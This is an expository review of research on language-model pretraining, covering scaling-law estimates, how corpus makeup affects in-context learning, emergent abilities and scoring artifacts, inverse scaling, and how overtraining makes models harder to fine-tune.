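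The floor, *E*, depends on the kind of text and how it is split into tokens. More predictable text would have a lower floor, so a laboratory that changes its corpus cannot reuse the old *E*. The best division of compute between model size and training tokens changes less from one corpus to another. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget experiment on the C4 corpus and on computer code, the exponents for model size were 0.50 and 0.53. Text quality may still affect the division. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek that better data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

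The formulas also assume fresh text. The DeepMind team's *D* is the number of tokens processed, nearly all of them new, so the equation treats a second reading of a text the same as a first. Researchers later fitted separate laws for repeated text. The equation also can't describe overfitting, because it always gives a larger model a lower loss. It is inaccurate when text is very scarce, too. After 1,000 tokens of training, the published data term would be 59, while a model that gave equal probability to all 32,168 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of only 10.4. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the formula fitted them badly.

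### How far the laws extrapolate

Chinchilla's size was extrapolated from much smaller training runs. The largest of the nine fixed budgets was about a two-hundredth of Gopher's compute, and the three methods put the best size for Gopher's budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model's wins across many tasks are good evidence for training smaller models on more text, but one model isn't enough to find the exact optimum. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the relation between compute and best size bends at the top of their range, and that their smallest and largest models gave different estimates. They suspected they were still overestimating the best size for large budgets.

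Later work has found that the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters is more robust than the constants used to derive it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in the DeepMind paper differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model designs listed beside them. They re-fitted the equation with three versions of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying all of them by a constant left the exponents almost unchanged. Adding or subtracting up to 40 million parameters, slightly less than the smallest model has, moved α between 0.20 and 0.48 and the floor between 1.57 and 1.90. An error that is negligible for a large model but substantial for a small one can therefore distort the whole fit, much as the uncounted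 final layer did in 2020.

The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is still uncertain for very large runs. Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times Chinchilla's compute. By the 6*ND* estimate, that range runs from a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens to one with 650 billion parameters trained on 26 trillion. Because there had been little research on how best to estimate scaling laws, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, by Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, has since collected the losses and test scores of 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 laws.

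Within the tested range, the formulas give good reason to expect that more fresh text will lower the loss by a predictable, shrinking amount. They are much less reliable for estimating how much improvement remains, which depends on the distance to the loss floor. For Chinchilla, that distance is 0.25 with the published constants and 0.16 with the re-fitted ones.

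## 2022 to 2026: which texts teach a model to learn from a few examples

A token of news and a token from a blog can differ greatly in value for few-shot learning, though the scaling formulas count them the same. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) at Naver, a South Korean internet company, found this with HyperCLOVA, the company's Korean counterpart of GPT-3. In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, they trained small versions of the model on different parts of its corpus and tested each with examples in the prompt. They also trained the same model on different amounts of distinct text and measured its few-shot scores, a comparison missing from the T5 and GPT-3 work.

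### Seven sources of Korean text

The whole corpus held about 562 billion tokens, almost half of them from blogs. The rest included posts from online communities, news, comment threads, a question-and-answer site, encyclopedias, and Modu, a set of five public collections of written and spoken Korean. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and processed about 150 billion tokens, so the models with small corpora went through them many times. The encyclopedia model began to overfit, so the team used a copy saved a sixth of the way through its training.

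The table covers three of the tests. In the first, the model labels film reviews as positive or negative after 70 examples. In the second, it answers a question about a passage after four solved questions about the same passage, and only exact answers count. In the third, it sorts news headlines into seven topics after 70 examples. The team measured every model's perplexity on the same held-out text, drawn from all seven sources.

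| Training text | Distinct tokens | Perplexity | Film reviews | Reading | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 150 billion | 120 | 84.6 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Blogs | 150 billion | 152 | 83.5 | 50.7 | 60.7 |
| Online communities | 83 billion | 171 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |
| News | 73 billion | 235 | 50.7 | 0.1 | 14.4 |
| Comments | 41 billion | 225 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 36.2 |
| Questions and answers | 27 billion | 188 | 54.7 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
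| Modu | 6 billion | 226 | 69.9 | 30.2 | 43.3 |
| Encyclopedias | 1.7 billion | 549 | 53.8 | 0.7 | 28.0 |
| Communities and news | 150 billion | 154 | 54.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| Communities, questions and answers | 110 billion | 142 | 76.4 | 38.5 | 57.0 |
| Questions and answers, encyclopedias | 29 billion | 165 | 59.2 | 42.1 | 42.8 |
| Always the most common answer | | | 50.4 | 0.0 | 8.3 |

Corpus size did not determine whether in-context learning appeared. A model trained on Modu, with 6 billion tokens, outscored one trained on community posts and news, with 150 billion, on all three tests. Some corpora that failed separately worked when combined. Models trained on the question-and-answer site and on the encyclopedias scored 4.9 and 0.7 in reading, while a model trained on both scored 42.1. Shin and colleagues suggest that predicting varied text amounts to practicing many different tasks, and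 that a corpus with both passages and answered questions prepares a model for reading tests. Their results do not show how to predict which mixtures will work, since community posts and news still did poorly when combined.

Low perplexity did not guarantee high few-shot scores either. The model trained on community posts had the second-lowest perplexity of the single-source models, yet it learned almost nothing from examples. The models trained on Modu and news had similar perplexities but very different few-shot scores. Within a single training run, however, few-shot scores rose steadily as perplexity fell. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable guide to the progress of one run but a poor basis for choosing between corpora.

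Pretraining on relevant text does not guarantee that a model can learn from examples. With no examples, the news model scored 48.0 on headlines, compared with 42.8 for the full-mixture model. With 70 examples, the news model's score fell to 14.4, while the full-mixture model's rose to 59.6. The choice of corpus made much less difference when the team fine-tuned the models.

To test the effect of the amount of text alone, Shin and colleagues trained models on random samples of the full mixture, again for 150 billion tokens each.

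| Distinct tokens | Film reviews | Reading | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 billion | 84.6 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| 56 billion | 84.4 | 55.1 | 51.9 |
| 6 billion | 74.7 | 36.7 | 30.2 |

More distinct text clearly helped between 6 and 56 billion tokens. Beyond that it helped little, except on headlines, where scores varied widely from trial to trial. A model with 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results. Half a billion distinct tokens had been nearly enough for T5 after fine-tuning, so few-shot learning seems to need far more distinct text, although the two experiments also differ in language, model and tests. Few-shot performance can also change abruptly with corpus size. With blogs alone, halving the corpus from 54 to 27 billion tokens raised perplexity only from 156 to 166 but cut the reading score from 49.1 to 10.9. The team trained one small model per corpus, so the exact thresholds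 may not hold elsewhere.

### Inferring a hidden topic

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers one reason why the source of the text could matter. Most documents stick to one kind of content. A short biography, for example, gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out from the earlier words which kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden kind a concept, and they argue that a model infers it from a few-shot prompt in the same way. If the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", the model infers the biography pattern and continues with "Polish".

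In symbols, the model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it has learned:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Each example raises the probability a model assigns to the right concept. Suppose a model starts out giving equal probability to biographies and one other concept, and each example is four times as likely under the biography concept. After one, two and three examples, the odds in favor of biographies are 4, 16 and 64 to 1, or probabilities of 80%, 94% and 98%.

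Prompts differ from ordinary text, though, because no biography jumps from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi. Such jumps may lower the odds of the right concept. If each jump halved the odds, they would grow only to 2, 4 and 8 to 1, and if each cut them to a quarter, more examples would not help. Xie and colleagues proved that with unlimited examples the model gives the best possible answers as long as the evidence within each example outweighs the error from the jumps. Longer examples provide more evidence per jump. The proof assumes that the model has learned its pretraining text perfectly and that the text included the concept behind the prompt.

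"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tested its theory on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as predicted. In-context learning failed when the pretraining text came from a single concept, when its tokens followed one another at random, or when the prompt used a concept missing from pretraining.

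Loss again predicted in-context accuracy poorly. The largest transformer (the network design behind T5 and GPT-3) reached a held-out loss of 1.33 and an accuracy of 84.7%. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, had a quarter as many parameters and a slightly worse loss of 1.35, but its accuracy was 95.8%.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues generalize the argument in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025). A model trained on sequences from many sources has to adapt to its context to predict well, and they derive a mathematical link between its performance on a task in the prompt and all the tasks in its pretraining. This fits the HyperCLOVA mixtures, though the paper's experiments also used artificial data.

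### Rare items that come in bursts

A model can also learn to use its context because it has no better source of information. An unusual surname may appear in very few documents, but several times in each. A model has little chance to memorize facts about that person, but it can use the earlier text in the document. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested whether this pattern produces in-context learning in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*.

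One experiment used images of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A transformer saw eight images, each followed by a numerical label, and had to predict the label of a ninth. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times with its label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so in these sequences the model could either copy the label or rely on having memorized it, which the researchers call in-weights learning.

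The researchers tested the two strategies separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the model characters absent from training and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so the model could find the answer only in the sequence. To test in-weights learning, they used a character that did not appear earlier in the sequence, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

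In-context learning grew stronger and in-weights learning weaker as the share of bursty sequences rose. The same happened as the number of characters grew from 100 to 1,600 and then 12,800, which made each one rarer. Giving a character several possible labels also favored in-context learning, as did using varied drawings of it, probably because both made memorizing harder.

Large language models can both memorize and learn from context, and Chan and colleagues found a condition under which their small model could too. They made each character's frequency proportional to 1/*r*^α, where *r* is its rank from most to least common. With α = 0, every character was equally common and the model learned only from context. With a large α, it mostly memorized a few very common characters. At about α = 1, it memorized the common characters and used context for new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages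 roughly follow the same curve with α near 1.

Experiments supporting this explanation and the hidden-topic theory gave conflicting results about network design. Chan and colleagues could not get any recurrent network, including LSTMs, above chance on new characters, while LSTMs did best on the artificial text of Xie and colleagues. The details of an artificial task can evidently change which networks succeed, and this is a reason to look for evidence in real text.

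### Parallel phrases in real text

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for such evidence in web pages. These pages rarely contain lists of solved examples, but they often repeat a pattern. A passage on health statistics may mention "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, infant mortality "in 2013". A model can use the first phrase to predict that the second will end in a year. Chen and colleagues call two phrases that follow the same pattern in one context window (the text the model reads at once) a parallel structure.

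They found the phrases and measured their importance in four steps:

1. Adjust a small pretrained model (GPT-2, with 117 million parameters) slightly to make it better at predicting the end of an earlier phrase.
2. Check how much this raises the probability of the last word of a later phrase. A large rise suggests that the two phrases share a pattern.
3. In the highest-scoring pairs, replace the last token of the later phrase with a random one.
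4. Continue pretraining GPT-2 models of four sizes on the damaged text, then test them with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt.

The nine test tasks included changing a verb's tense, telling synonyms from antonyms and copying a list. Breaking the parallel phrases cut in-context accuracy, measured above chance, by 51.1% on average, while replacing the same number of tokens at random places, as a control, cut it by 1.5%. The effect was proportionally weaker in the larger models, though still large. Average accuracy fell from 17.3 points above chance to 5.1 in the smallest model, and from 38.7 to 24.0 in the largest, which had 1.6 billion parameters.

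To check whether accuracy had fallen because the models forgot how to do the tasks, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned them on 128 examples of each task. The models trained with broken parallel phrases scored 49.9 to 62.4, depending on size, against 50.4 to 62.1 for the control, so the damage was almost entirely to their ability to learn from the prompt. Repetition explains only part of the effect, since few-shot accuracy still fell by 37.9% when the researchers left repeated phrases intact.

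This is the strongest evidence that a particular feature of real text produces in-context learning. However, the researchers started from models that had already finished pretraining, and the random words taught those models that patterns in the context were unreliable. The experiment shows that breaking parallel phrases harms in-context learning, but not that a corpus with more of them would produce a better few-shot learner.

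### Recall or generalization

Few-shot accuracy can also depend on how often the items in a question appeared in pretraining. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied this in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, because its developers had published its 800 GB corpus. They counted how often each number appeared in the corpus and compared the counts with the model's accuracy at arithmetic. The model's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher on multiplications starting with 24 than on those starting with 23, which appeared less often.

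The table gives GPT-J's accuracy and its performance gap, which is accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers minus accuracy on the least frequent tenth. For time units, Razeghi and colleagues counted how often the number appeared near the unit.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 |
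| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Minutes to seconds | 2 | 25.5 | 62.5 |
| Minutes to seconds | 16 | 58.4 | 82.7 |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5 | 38.8 |
| Decades to years | 16 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Multiplication accuracy was much higher when the first number was common in the pretraining corpus than when it was rare, even though the "rare" numbers each appeared millions of times. If the model had learned to multiply, its accuracy should depend much less on which number came first. When the task was converting minutes to seconds, extra examples in the prompt raised accuracy mainly for numbers that were more common in the corpus.

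The counts do not prove that GPT-J was reciting answers. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and frequent numbers may also be easier to work with, since numbers like 10 and 20 are both common in text and simple to multiply. With 16 examples, GPT-J correctly converted decades to years for every number tested, which is evidence against recall because the task only requires adding a zero. The search of GPT-3's corpus looked for exact copies of the test sums, so it could not detect an advantage from familiarity with single numbers.

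In experiments on artificial data, the small transformer that Chan and colleagues trained did almost as well with new characters as with familiar ones, so in-context learning can extend to items a model has never seen. The models in the hidden-topic experiments, however, failed with new concepts. These results suggest that pretraining lets a model apply familiar kinds of pattern to new items, and that new kinds of pattern are much harder. If so, more text helps few-shot learning partly by adding patterns and partly by making individual terms more familiar, and an average score does not separate the two effects.

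### In-context learning that fades

A model may lose in-context learning if it keeps training on the corpus that produced it. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the handwritten-character experiment with only bursty sequences and trained up to 100 times as long. The ability to use the context appeared, peaked and then gradually disappeared as in-weights learning replaced it. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss alone would not have revealed the change.

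This loss was surprising because copying from the sequence solved every training example. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying and memory compete for space inside the network, and that copying remains slightly imprecise because the attention mechanism never matches characters perfectly. Wider networks kept the ability longer. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reviews an explanation that copying is more accurate while the model has rarely seen a character, and memory becomes more accurate once the model has seen it often enough.

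Deeper networks did no better. Using more characters slowed the decline, as did using a frequency curve with α = 1. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameter values, seemed to prevent the decline throughout the training runs, but it also eliminated nearly all in-weights learning.

Every character in this setting kept the same label throughout training, so memorizing would always work eventually, whereas real text constantly introduces new names and uses old words in new ways. Text also has many rare items and a frequency curve like the one that delayed the decline. Singh and colleagues thought this might explain why nobody had reported a similar decline in large language models, but they did not test it. The risk would probably be greatest for a developer who repeated a small corpus many times, because its rare items would stop being rare.

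Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, followed real models through pretraining and mostly found the opposite trend. Their prompts define endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for "big", "-il" for "small", "-um" for "one" and "-nak" for "many". The prompt then shows three of the four combinations and asks for the missing one, "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the ending of the most similar example, "big one zud", gives "wug-or-um".

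The most detailed record comes from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Yang and colleagues blocked the model's access to parts of the prompt to see which part controlled its answer. Early in training, it was the ending of the similar example. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested word, "many", began to control the answer instead. The model chose among the four possible forms more accurately than chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it began to write the right form unaided at about 3.6 trillion. In this run, the model kept getting better at using the prompt as pretraining continued.

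Of 16 series of saved models, four ended with accuracy clearly above chance, one partly succeeded and 11 failed. In one of the four, the similar example's influence later grew again, a mild form of fading. Size did not explain the differences among finished models, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied while the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 applied the definitions.

The kind of text also mattered when Yang and colleagues continued pretraining a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A billion tokens of natural passages that define a term and later use it did not change the model's behavior, but artificial documents that defined endings and then had the model supply them did. Fine-tuning on other exercises taught models to follow redefined labels but did not change their performance on the endings task.

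### Examples in the prompt today

Examples now help post-trained models much less than they helped GPT-3. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared giving the problem alone, adding the phrase "Let's think step by step", and adding up to 16 worked examples, taken from the dataset or from the model's own correct solutions. The last two columns give the best result for each kind of example.

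| Model | Problem alone | With the phrase | Dataset examples | Own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Mathstral, which its developer had tuned for mathematics, scored almost 10 points lower with examples from the dataset than with none. Using its own solutions as examples caused no such drop, so the dataset's terse style probably interfered with its usual way of working. Llama, the least specialized of the three, gained 13 points from dataset examples, but a single phrase raised its score as much. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) likewise attributes the remaining value of worked examples in strong models mainly to showing the expected format, but acknowledges that they may still help weaker models reason.

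The scoring method can exaggerate how much a model learns from examples. When a program graded answers by looking for the dataset's answer marker, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% with one example and 81.1% with 16. When a follow-up prompt asked the model for its final number instead, the scores were 86.9% and 84.5%. Most of the apparent gain in the first comparison therefore came from the model learning where to put its answer.

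Examples still help a little on some language tests. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports scores for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models on tests of whether one text supports another. On the five tests that used the same questions each time, five examples changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +5.0 points. The larger model rose from 56.8% to 60.8% on the hardest round of ANLI, on which most GPT-3 models had stayed near chance. When the researchers deleted the nouns from the test sentences, examples without nouns helped no more than complete ones, so the model was not using the examples to adapt to the altered task.

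Pushkin and colleagues complain that reports on new models still commonly use few-shot prompts, which may understate what post-trained models can do. These prompts suit base models better, because base models haven't been trained to follow instructions and examples are often the simplest way to show them what kind of answer to give. Few-shot tests are also useful in research on pretraining itself. They clearly showed the differences between the HyperCLOVA corpora and between the damaged GPT-2 models, which fine-tuning nearly erased.

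## 2022 to 2026: abilities that stall or get worse with more pretraining

Average loss falls smoothly as pretraining grows, but a particular ability can stay at chance for a long time and then rise, or get worse. A model can also improve throughout pretraining and still perform worse after fine-tuning than one pretrained on less text. Since 2022 researchers have documented examples of each. They disagree about how many of the sudden rises are real, and several of the declines reversed in larger models.

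### Abilities that appear only in large models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not predict it. The paper gives dozens of examples, including a set of arithmetic problems that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on these until they reached 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, and then improved sharply. On the same problems, the rise in Google's LaMDA family came at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOP.

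Another example is WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Skeptics of GPT-3 had pointed to it in 2020. With one example in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. Google's PaLM also failed at 62 billion parameters, but beat chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. PaLM has the same left-to-right design that Brown and colleagues had suspected of causing GPT-3's failure, so a larger model was enough to beat chance.

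Making models larger may not have been the only way to gain these abilities. Tay's *On Emergence, Scaling and Inductive Bias* describes an experiment in which Google researchers continued PaLM's training with an objective that included filling gaps in text. With 0.1% more compute, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions matched the original 540-billion-parameter model on some difficult tasks. A forecast based on size alone would have greatly overestimated how large a model those tasks required.

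### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the chance of a completely correct answer is:

exact match = *p*^*L*

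For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 82% |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.90 to 0.99, exact match on a 20-token answer rises from 12% to 82%. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.70 gets 14 of the 20 tokens right on average, but it would probably score zero on a test of 200 questions and seem to lack the ability. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true, but it gives curves much like the published ones.

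Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its accuracy on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size. When they instead scored the same outputs by how many tokens had to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match.

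On BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the tasks were scored with the Brier score instead. Choosing a strict enough score also produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported them.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make steady progress look sudden. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They thought the scoring method did not fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks.

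### Forecasting one particular ability

The scoring argument gives forecasters a smoother quantity to follow, but they still have to convert it into the result users care about, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The conversion magnifies small errors. In the 20-token example, a forecaster who expects a per-token accuracy of 0.99 predicts 82% exact match, but if the accuracy turns out to be 0.97, exact match is only 54%. Forecasters also need the per-token accuracy on that task for a model nobody has trained yet, which they can't get from a forecast of average loss. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

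Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models' performance on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese, throughout pretraining. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve at about the same point, once pretraining loss had dropped below a threshold. Loss is therefore a better guide than model size to when improvement starts, but forecasters still have to find the threshold for each task.

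Chance can also affect how well a network generalizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* tests small networks trained on addition and scores each by its highest loss on any single token of the answer, a measure that changes smoothly. Even with this score, networks that differed only in their random seeds fell into separate groups when tested on longer sums than they had trained on. A forecast that is accurate for the average network could therefore be wrong for the particular network a laboratory trains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps.

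### A contest to find tasks that get worse

Many emergent abilities start at chance and improve with scale, but researchers had also seen a few abilities get worse, which they call inverse scaling. On TruthfulQA, larger models had repeated common misconceptions more often than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find more cases. Each entry included at least 300 test questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and results from GPT-3 models. The organizers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to catch any that only exploited quirks of GPT-3.

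Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes of $5,000. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, so the questions were not tricks. The organizers awarded no second or grand prize because no entry convincingly showed that the failure it tested would have serious practical consequences.

Memo Trap prompts a model to write a quotation ending in a particular word, such as "heavy", and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to complete the saying with "fonder". In NeQA, a winning entry that tests negation, a question might be what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models answered almost at random. Larger models could match "beagle" to "dog" but failed to account for the "not", so they did worse than chance.

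McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

- **A strong prior.** The model follows text it has memorized over instructions in the prompt, as in Memo Trap.
- **Unwanted imitation.** The training text contains people's mistakes, and a better predictor reproduces them more faithfully.
- **A distractor task.** An easier task resembles the real one, and the model learns to do the easier one first, as in NeQA.
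- **Misleading examples.** The solved examples in the prompt are correct but also fit a wrong rule.

Misleading examples create the same kind of ambiguity as the MSGS tasks. In Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given its odds. In the ten or so examples, every sensible bet won and every foolish one lost, but the final question describes a foolish bet that won. Larger models were better at finding a rule in the examples, but many chose the rule of judging bets by their outcomes.

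The evidence for imitation as a cause is weaker. The only winning task in that group was Modus Tollens, in which models judge whether an argument is valid. Most small models scored near 100% and most larger ones near zero. But every argument was valid, so the right answer was always "Yes", and the small models' high scores may only reflect a bias toward that word.

### Declines that reversed

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM on all 11 tasks. Its largest version was trained with almost five times the compute of any model in the contest. On six tasks, scores fell and then rose again as model size increased. The table shows PaLM's results by model size and the results McKenzie and colleagues collected for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

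| Task | What the model must do | PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Give a famous saying a new ending | Fell, then rose | Below chance |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence without fixing its errors | Fell, then rose | No score |
| Redefine | Use a familiar symbol with a new meaning | Fell | No score |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a command without obeying it | Fell | No score |
| Modus Tollens | Recognize a valid argument | Fell, then rose | Nearly perfect |
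| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Fell | Mixed |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Fell, then rose | No score |
| Sig Figs | Round to a number of significant figures | Fell, then rose | No score |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | Fell | Good |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Fell, then rose | Perfect |
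| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after similar examples | Rose | Nearly perfect |

Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can do the real task. Even where the decline reversed, the largest PaLM model often scored no higher than the smallest.

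Better prompts helped PaLM considerably. With one solved example, its performance became flat or turned upward at the largest size on the four tasks where it had only declined with size. When the example also included the reasoning, PaLM improved steadily with size on four tasks, including NeQA, and solved Modus Tollens almost perfectly at every size. The PaLM models evidently had more ability than the original prompts showed. But solved examples sometimes hurt other models, and in the contest they made every tested model worse at Sig Figs.

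GPT-4 did well on four of the six tasks it had results for, but it did worse on Memo Trap than any GPT-3 model. OpenAI disclosed too little to tell whether the gains came from pretraining, post-training or both. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of late 2026, so its poor result on Memo Trap is weak evidence about them.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compares Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on ordinary benchmarks. Larger models did worse on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark, 115 problems in all. On those problems, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68%, and those with 70 billion or more scored 41–54%. Selecting these problems accounts for some of the gap, because larger models would do worse on some problems by chance. The result still shows how average scores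 can rise while scores on some problems fall. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes models getting worse as they reason for longer before answering, but this involves no change in pretraining.

### More pretraining, then worse after fine-tuning

In the prize tasks, the pretrained model itself got worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case where the base model kept improving but the fine-tuned one did not. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions, using the learning rate that worked best for it.

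The base model improved steadily on every test up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations labeled with human preferences, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It was also up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following. Overall, it performed at the level of a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining did not improve the fine-tuned model. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

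The effect of longer pretraining depends on the task. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving those answers but made the model worse at PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no decline after up to 3 trillion tokens. The smaller model had processed about 3,000 tokens per parameter, the larger ones about 430. Ratios like the smaller model's occur in practice. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, processed 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter.

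### Why the parameters become more fragile

The OLMo-1B copies came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later copies differed from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens they were trained on. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of C4. Every run ended with a learning rate of zero.

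They then added random noise to the parameters and measured how much perplexity on C4 rose. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with more pretraining, which they call progressive sensitivity. Early in pretraining, the base model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, so the noisy model improved too. Past a certain number of tokens, the growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement, and the noisy model's perplexity began to rise. This turning point came sooner with more noise.

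Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. A lower rate can limit the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task. Even with the best rate for each new task, C4 perplexity eventually rose with longer pretraining on four of six datasets, and performance on the new task worsened on two. The models were very small, and perplexity on web text is only an indirect measure of the knowledge they kept.

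The theoretical part of the work uses a simple network that multiplies its input by two *d* × *d* matrices. During pretraining, this network learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If someone then adds noise with variance γ² to both matrices, learning feature *n*, of strength σₙ, changes the expected loss after the noise by at least:

(2*d*γ² − σₙ) × σₙ

Suppose 2*d*γ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1 can then lower the loss by up to 0.5, but learning one of strength 0.4 must raise it by at least 0.04. Noise can damage each feature the network learns, and for the weak features it learns late, the added loss outweighs the benefit. Springer and colleagues also proved that if the new task differs enough from the original one, longer pretraining eventually makes this network worse at the original task after fine-tuning. A penalty for moving far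 from the pretrained parameters delays the decline but leaves the network worse at the new task. Language models are not linear networks, so the proof shows that the mechanism is possible but does not establish that it will affect any particular model.

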